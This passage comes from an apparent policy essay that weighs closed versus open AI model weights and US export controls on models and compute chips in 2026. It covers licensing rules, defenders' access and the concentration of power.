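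On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison quotes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed the letter. Barnett goes further and wants governments to halt dangerous training.

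### Who bears the cost

Keeping weights closed gives a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, much power over who uses the best models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to require export licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. National Law Review reports that most of the world lost access for about three weeks. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. At a G7 lunch in June, President Macron warned that American power to switch off models overnight would harm the economies that relied on them and the American companies.

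The same power makes a closed model controllable. The Commerce Department could stop most people from using Fable almost at once because they had never had the weights. Nobody can do that with K3. A government that wants to keep this control while limiting abuse could publish its orders, give companies a quick appeal, and require approval from more than one authority. A foreign government that does not trust Washington would still have good reason to prefer a model it can download.

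Closed weights can also deprive defenders of tools. BIS cited defensive research as one reason for exempting open models, and Hugging Face needed open models to investigate the July break-in. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that openness necessarily favours defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and his main example is biology. The answer may differ between software and biology, so neither side can settle the question in general.

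Early access to a closed model, like the access Google is giving to Gemini 4 Argon, helps defenders the company knows, such as large security firms. It does less for hospitals, small software projects and anyone in a country the developer does not serve. If older open models are good enough for most defensive work, this gap matters less, and that would be a reason to restrict only the few models with unusually dangerous abilities.

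Controls on compute burden more people, because most chips run harmless models. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), under the November rule suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, including companies behind intermediaries. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Katten also advises lenders to add export checks before they finance a data centre.

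High thresholds spare most people these burdens. The November rule will hardly affect a small company renting a few chips, and even the 2025 rule had exceptions for modest quantities. But the allowance that spares small companies is also enough to run dozens of copies of a dangerous model. Situations 3 and 4 would therefore need the kind of control that burdens ordinary users most.

The legal basis for controlling remote access to compute is uncertain too. BIS previously held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and a court might agree.

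Compute controls can also concentrate power. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Brazilian cloud company now needs a licence to buy chips that a US-headquartered competitor in São Paulo can get without one.
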